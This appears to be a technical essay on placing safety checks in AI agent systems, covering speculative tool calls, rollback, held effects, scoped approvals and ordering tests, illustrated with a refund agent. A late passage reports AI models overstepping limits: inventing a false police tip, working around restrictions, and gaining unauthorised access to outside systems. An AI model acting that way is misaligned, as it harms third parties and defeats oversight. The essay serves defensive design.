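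Rashidi lists the two Claude Code flaws under "real-world incidents", but the survey mentions no losses from them. Charikov and colleagues demonstrated the Cursor flaw themselves and reported no victims. Flaws in products people were using are stronger evidence than failures on a benchmark, but they aren't evidence of harm.

### Starting the next step early

A model can request several tool calls at once, and the agent can run them in parallel. This is safe if the calls are independent, but two purchases that share a budget need a joint check, as did the two doctors' requests to leave the rota.

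Parallel tool calls save little time, because each step usually depends on the one before. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 recorded sessions of coding agents. The agents spent an average of 9,315 seconds (about 2.6 hours) per session waiting for tools, and parallel calls saved only 54 seconds of that.

Speculative actions can save more time. While the agent waits, a faster model guesses what will happen next, and the system starts the following step based on that guess. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Speculative Actions* with two agents playing chess. While one agent considered its move, the system guessed three likely moves and began working out the other agent's reply to each. One of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time on average.

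They also calculated the most time this method can save. If each guess is right with probability *p*, then for each step the agent waits for, an average of *p* further steps are already under way. The saving is therefore at most *p*/(1 + *p*), which is about 35% for the chess games and 50% if every guess is right. The actual saving was smaller because guessing also takes time, and because starting early saves little when the reply is easy.

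Systems that guess several steps ahead can exceed this limit. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an agent's past actions to predict what that agent would do next. This made agents up to 60% faster, with no systematic change in how often they completed their tasks.

A wrong guess costs only some computing if the early step was a search, but it could be serious if the step was an order or a deletion. The researchers who propose these methods mostly recognise this and restrict what may start early:

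- *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) allows only cheap tools that neither depend on stored state nor change it, unless the system has a way to undo their work.
- *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) assumes read-only tools, and says that orders, messages and changes to records would need extra safeguards such as rollback or human confirmation.
- *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lets a weak model read freely but consults a stronger one before any action that changes something.
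- *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) also accepts a write if repeating it with the right data replaces the wrong version. It calls its rule "a hard precondition, not a tuning knob".

Ye and colleagues are more permissive, because they count a refund or a replacement as reversing a step. But a refund is only a compensating transaction, and the refunded customer may still have missed the last ticket.

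A designer might instead start any step that the model is confident about. *SPECMEM* (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation with 14 tools that were unsafe to start early and seven that were safe. Relying on confidence reduced the harm from wrong guesses, whereas relying on each tool's declared side effects eliminated it by design. The second approach delayed about 41 correct guesses in a stream of 400 calls, while about 214 safe calls still started early. The result depends on every tool's declaration being accurate.

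TomasuLLM can start some steps that change files, because it holds back their effects as Speck did for security checks:

1. While a tool runs, one model drafts the agent's next action and another predicts the result, so that drafting can continue further ahead.
2. The system runs each drafted action on a private copy of the files and blocks anything it can't hold back, such as sending data over a network.
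3. It records which version of each file the action read and what the action would change.
4. When the agent reaches that point and requests the same action, the system confirms that those files haven't changed since.
5. If they haven't, it releases the result and applies the changes. Otherwise it discards the private copy and runs the action normally.

Some steps never start early, including drafted edits, restarts of shared services and final submissions. TomasuLLM made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three sets of coding tasks. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of its decisions to accept or reject early work and found none that wrongly accepted a result. This is good evidence that starting work early gives the same result as waiting, but the audit didn't test whether the agent's actions were safe.

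### Read-only steps still reveal something

Most of these conditions treat reading as harmless, although a search sent to another company discloses what the agent is looking for. The company can keep that information even if the agent never uses the answer, so the search has an effect without changing any data.

*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, which it needs. To save time, it also searches for free apartments, eviction law and loan rates, in case the user asks about them next. The user never mentioned eviction or debt, but the search companies now have a record that suggests both.

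The researchers measured this with 30 invented tasks, each with a sensitive topic. A language model saw only the calls that outside services would receive and tried to pick the topic from a list. It was right 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made speculative ones. Neither limiting speculation to read-only tools nor deleting sensitive details after the calls had gone out lowered the 97% figure. In a larger test with 150 tasks and topics, where the agent made its own plans, the model identified only about 10%, so the result depends heavily on the task.

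Changing the call before it was sent helped. Replacing sensitive phrases with general ones reduced the figure from 97% to 53%, and answering speculative calls from a local source reduced it to 42%, about the same as without speculation.

Speculation shortened the typical task by 5.4% with one search tool and 12.3% with several tools running at once. Rewriting the calls first reduced that saving by at most 1.5 percentage points. Between 82% and 89% of the speculative calls were unnecessary, so without that protection most of the extra disclosures saved the user no time.

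## Placing checks in an agent system

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, asks the courier whether the parcel has come back, drafts a refund and a reply, sends the money and emails the customer. An automatic fraud check screens every request, and a manager has to approve refunds above £200.

To decide where the checks go, the shop's programmers need to know which actions they can take back, and until when.

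| Action | Type | Commit point |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email and the order | Read-only | None |
| Ask the courier about the parcel | Read-only, but discloses something | When the request leaves the shop |
| Draft the refund and the reply | Reversible | None while the drafts stay in the shop's system |
| Mark the order as refunded | Reversible | When someone acts on the mark, for example by restocking the item |
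| Send the money | Irreversible | When the payment provider accepts the instruction |
| Email the customer | Irreversible | When the message leaves the shop's mail server |

The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but this is only a compensating transaction, and a dishonest customer will ignore the request.

### What an agent system can undo

Several recent systems give agents something like a database transaction, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM works out a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves the state before each group of actions so that a separate undo agent can restore it. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and reports that undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, is rarer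 still.

An action may destroy the information needed to undo it, so the undo often has to be planned beforehand. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool therefore has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that acts, and one that reverses the action. A tool that deletes a database, for example, copies it first. Tools that make payments or send external mail have no part that reverses the action, so the system does not run them until every agent ahead in the queue has committed its work.

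In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a hold. Their tasks included an email that the system should not have sent, for instance because another step had failed or timed out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate for completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
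| Hold the email until the task commits | 0 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but with email wrongly classified | 300 |

In a matching test, every method delivered all 500 emails it should have sent, so the hold did not block valid messages. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most for the refund agent, because the protection depends on whether a programmer classified each tool correctly.

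The refund agent takes two irreversible actions, sending the payment and emailing the confirmation, and the shop can't guarantee that either both happen or neither does. The payment should go first. If the email then fails, the customer still has the money and the shop can send the email later, whereas sending the email first could leave the customer with a false confirmation if the payment fails.

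### Put the check beside the tool

The payment tool should run the fraud check, in line with OpenAI's advice on tools that have side effects. The tool then checks every payment it makes, whichever agent requested it. The tool should also hold the only copy of the payment credentials, because an agent that can run shell commands might otherwise make payments without using the tool.

The drawback is that someone has to describe every tool correctly. In Atomix, a short piece of code for each tool lists the records that the tool reads or changes. When Mohammadi and colleagues made these lists too narrow, the system let through 66 rule violations in 200 trials.

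A check on a single call can also miss a problem that develops over several. Six refunds of £150 to the same customer add up to £900, but each is below the manager's limit. The payment tool has to check the total of recent refunds as well as the current one.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole task before releasing any of its effects. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records which earlier results went into the message, makes file changes on a private copy, and holds outgoing messages in an "outbox" until the task passes the check.

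Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected another five only after the action had taken effect, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon targets, so this result is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks. On two standard sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

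### Approve one exact action

When a tool needs approval, OpenAI's Agents SDK pauses the run and records a request instead of calling the tool. The application can store the paused run and resume it after a person decides. For authorised security work, OpenAI tells developers to give the reviewer the exact proposed action and to check its target, arguments and time window against the agreed scope.

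The refund agent needs the same precision. A manager's approval of a large refund could specify:

- a payment of £240;
- to the card that paid for order 1043;
- while the order record is still at version 7;
- once only, before 5 p.m. today.

If the agent then tries to pay £420, or to pay another card, the payment tool rejects the payment. If a colleague has meanwhile refunded the customer by phone, the order is at version 8, so the approval no longer applies.

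Strict approvals create extra work. If the customer corrects a phone number, the order's version may change, and the manager then has to approve the refund again. Programmers can avoid this by giving payments and returns their own version number, but they might leave out a field that matters. Chen and colleagues suggest reusing approvals within a limited scope as a future way to make Cordon faster. A reused approval is a cached verdict, so it would need its own expiry time or version check.

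### Recheck after a delay

The manager may take two hours to answer. OpenAI's guide explains how to resume a run after a long review, but doesn't tell developers to confirm that the facts haven't changed. The payment tool should do this by comparing the version number again just before it pays.

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows why the length of the delay matters. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell further behind after each attempt. The designers had expected an Enactor to occasionally install a slightly old plan, which would have been harmless, but not one old enough for the clean-up to delete.

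Comparing version numbers takes milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that the tool will sometimes reject a payment that a manager has just approved. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the benefit in a test where four agents competed to change two orders. At a 10% fault rate, 84% of runs finished without a conflict, a duplicate or a wrongly sent message. Without the rule that cancels work based on out-of-date reads, only 65% did. At a 30% fault rate, removing the rule reduced the figure from 65% to 25%.

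### Start early and hold the effects

Suppose the fraud check takes 8 seconds, the courier takes 1 second to reply, and the agent then needs 5 seconds to draft the refund and the email.

| Design | Money leaves after |
|---|---|
| Everything waits for the check | 14 seconds |
| The courier request goes out at once, but the money and email wait | 8 seconds |
| Nothing waits | 6 seconds |

The middle design holds back the money and email until the verdict arrives, as Speck held back a program's output.

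Holding the courier request until the check finishes as well would save no time, because the agent can't start drafting until the courier replies. The shop has to decide whether this one request can go out before then.

### Refuse when the check fails

If the fraud check times out, the payment tool should fail closed, as OpenAI advises for security work, and queue the refund for a person to review. The agent can still read emails and prepare drafts, since these have no outside effect. But if the check breaks on a Friday evening, customers may wait until Monday for their money.

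A check can also fail by returning an invalid response. During AWS's October outage, customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site was designed to bypass an account-information system if that system's responses were unsuccessful, but the system returned invalid responses instead, which blocked legitimate users. A refund tool should likewise have a rule for invalid responses as well as missing ones, but the rule should be to refuse the refund rather than bypass the check.

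The payment provider can time out too, perhaps after sending the money. If the agent tries again, the customer may get two refunds. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets the provider recognise a repeated instruction and pay only once. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an outgoing action unless such a reference shows that the earlier attempt did not complete.

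### When acting early is worthwhile

An effect should go ahead before the verdict only if

*V* > *p* × *H*

where *V* is the value of the time saved, *p* is the chance that the check will refuse, and *H* is the harm that nobody can undo afterwards. Over many requests, acting early gains *V* each time and loses *H* in a fraction *p* of cases.

Suppose a customer's waiting time is worth 0.1p per second, and the fraud check rejects 2% of requests. The courier charges 5p per query.

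- **Asking the courier early** saves 6 seconds, worth 0.6p. The expected loss is 2% of 5p, or 0.1p, so the request should go out at once.
- **Sending an £80 refund early** saves another 2 seconds, worth 0.2p. If the shop recovers half of the money it pays out wrongly, it loses £40 each time. The expected loss is 2% of £40, or 80p, so the payment should wait.

The payment calculation compares acting early with the held design. Comparing it with the slow design, in which everything waits, would count 6 seconds as a benefit of paying early, even though the shop can save that time safely.

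All these numbers are invented, but the decision on the payment doesn't depend much on them. The payment should wait for the check even if customers' time is worth 100 times as much, or if the check refuses only one request in 1,000. The decision on the courier is less secure, because it reverses if a wrongful request does more than 30p of harm, which it might if the parcel contains medicine and the request includes the reason for the return.

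The chance of a refusal is also hard to estimate. Past refusals include honest customers refused by mistake, which prevented no harm, so the past rate may be too high. But fraudsters who learn that the money leaves before the check finishes will send more requests, so a rate measured under a blocking check will be too low for an early payment. An average may also hide a rare but very large loss. The formula doesn't account for fairness, and the shop may gain the time while a customer suffers the harm, as with a disclosure.

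### Slow checks and weaker ones

A strict check gives no protection once someone switches it off. If a strict check stops 95% of wrongful refunds but 40% of shops disable it because it is slow, it stops only 57% across all shops. A faster check that stops 80% of wrongful refunds, and that 90% of shops keep, stops 72%. On these figures, a designer who insists on the strict check lets more wrongful refunds through.

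There is some evidence that people give up protection for speed. Ubuntu dropped graphics protections that Canonical considered redundant, and a help page suggests Azure's asynchronous filter when text arrives slowly. But nobody seems to have measured how often operators disable slow checks on agents, or whether a weaker check would have prevented more harm in those cases.

Most of an agent's work doesn't need a slow check. The refund agent can read and draft without waiting, and only its last two actions have to wait for the verdict. In the example, the agent takes 8 seconds instead of 14 and never pays a refund before the check finishes. The shop would have to care a great deal about saving the remaining 2 seconds to prefer a weaker check.

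Measurements of Cordon partly support this reply. In the 45 risky workflows, average task time rose from 25.55 seconds to 31.35, or 22.7%, when the system asked for approval and always got it. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks were about a quarter faster than with no protection, because the agent made fewer calls to its model. Some of that gain came from stopping harmful tasks early, so ordinary tasks may not get faster.

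The objection is stronger for human approval. The waits in Cordon's test averaged only 12 or 13 seconds, whereas a busy manager may take hours. Someone who has to approve every £5 refund may also stop reading the requests. The shop's £200 threshold weakens the check so that managers look properly at the large refunds. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the fraud check still screens the small refunds and the shop limits their total.

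### Finding out afterwards

A shop that accepts a weaker check may rely on later audits to catch the errors it misses. An audit can stop a fault from continuing, but it can't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent sends 200 refunds a day, and a fault makes 1% of them wrong, at £80 each. A nightly audit limits the loss to about £160. If nobody notices the fault for 72 days, the loss is £11,520.

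*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic took 72 days to notice one mistake by the model. It judged that the cases it had found did minimal real-world harm.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as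 spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it.

No source attributes the behaviour to a performance optimisation. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In the police case, the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. A check before each action that enforced only those written instructions might therefore have allowed the tip.

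A broader search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. Partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a failure caused by speed, but the failure was in the later search, not in a check on the model's actions. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

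Anthropic has since added a check that runs before an action takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Testing the order of events

Ordinary tests may never reveal that an action can take effect before its check returns a verdict. Howard said in Kazuya's transcript that a unit test of the AWS fault might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that causes the failure. If the test did fail once, an engineer might assume the problem was temporary and run it again.

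Testers can make the rare sequence common by delaying the check. For the refund agent, they could make the fraud check take a minute, return an error, return nonsense or never respond, and confirm each time that no money leaves. They should also change the order record while an approval is pending. Jepsen tests databases with similar deliberate faults. Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults before an action, after the action but before the tool replied, and during the undo.

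Logs can reveal failures during normal use. Each payment entry should include the number of the verdict that allowed it, and a program can then confirm that:

- the verdict was "allow";
- it covered the same amount, card and order version;
- the payment tool received it before sending the money.

Clocks on different machines may disagree by more than the time between the verdict and the payment, so the payment tool should number both events itself instead of relying on timestamps. The shop should also compare the log with the payment provider's statement, because a payment that appears only on the statement was made by a route that nobody was checking.

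Logs cover only what has already happened. In model checking, engineers describe a system's possible states and steps, and a program searches every sequence of those steps for one that breaks a rule. Suppose two copies of the refund agent handle the same order, and each takes four steps: read the order, get approval, recheck the version and pay. The eight steps can occur in 70 sequences. In 40 of them, both agents recheck before either pays, and the customer gets two refunds. These sequences are rare in practice because an agent pays within milliseconds of rechecking, so an ordinary test could easily miss them. Engineers can prevent the double refund by having the agent recheck the version and mark the order "refund in progress" in one database transaction. The second agent then finds that the version has changed and stops.

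After its outage, AWS built a model of this kind in a language called TLA+. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had drifted from it in small details. Howard's team therefore used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the model with the code that was running on the day of the outage. Some of the differences were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the fault. The team used the same comparison to check the repair, which was running in every region by 28 October.

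The shop should repeat these tests after every performance change, even one to a part unrelated to the check. Suppose the refund agent originally used a model that took 9 seconds to draft, and nobody had programmed the agent to wait for the fraud check. The courier took 1 more second, so the money left after 10 seconds, and the verdict always arrived first, after 8. The shop then switches to a model that drafts in 5 seconds. The money now leaves after 6 seconds, before the verdict, although nobody has changed the fraud check or the payment tool. A test that delayed the check by a minute would have found the missing wait before the switch.
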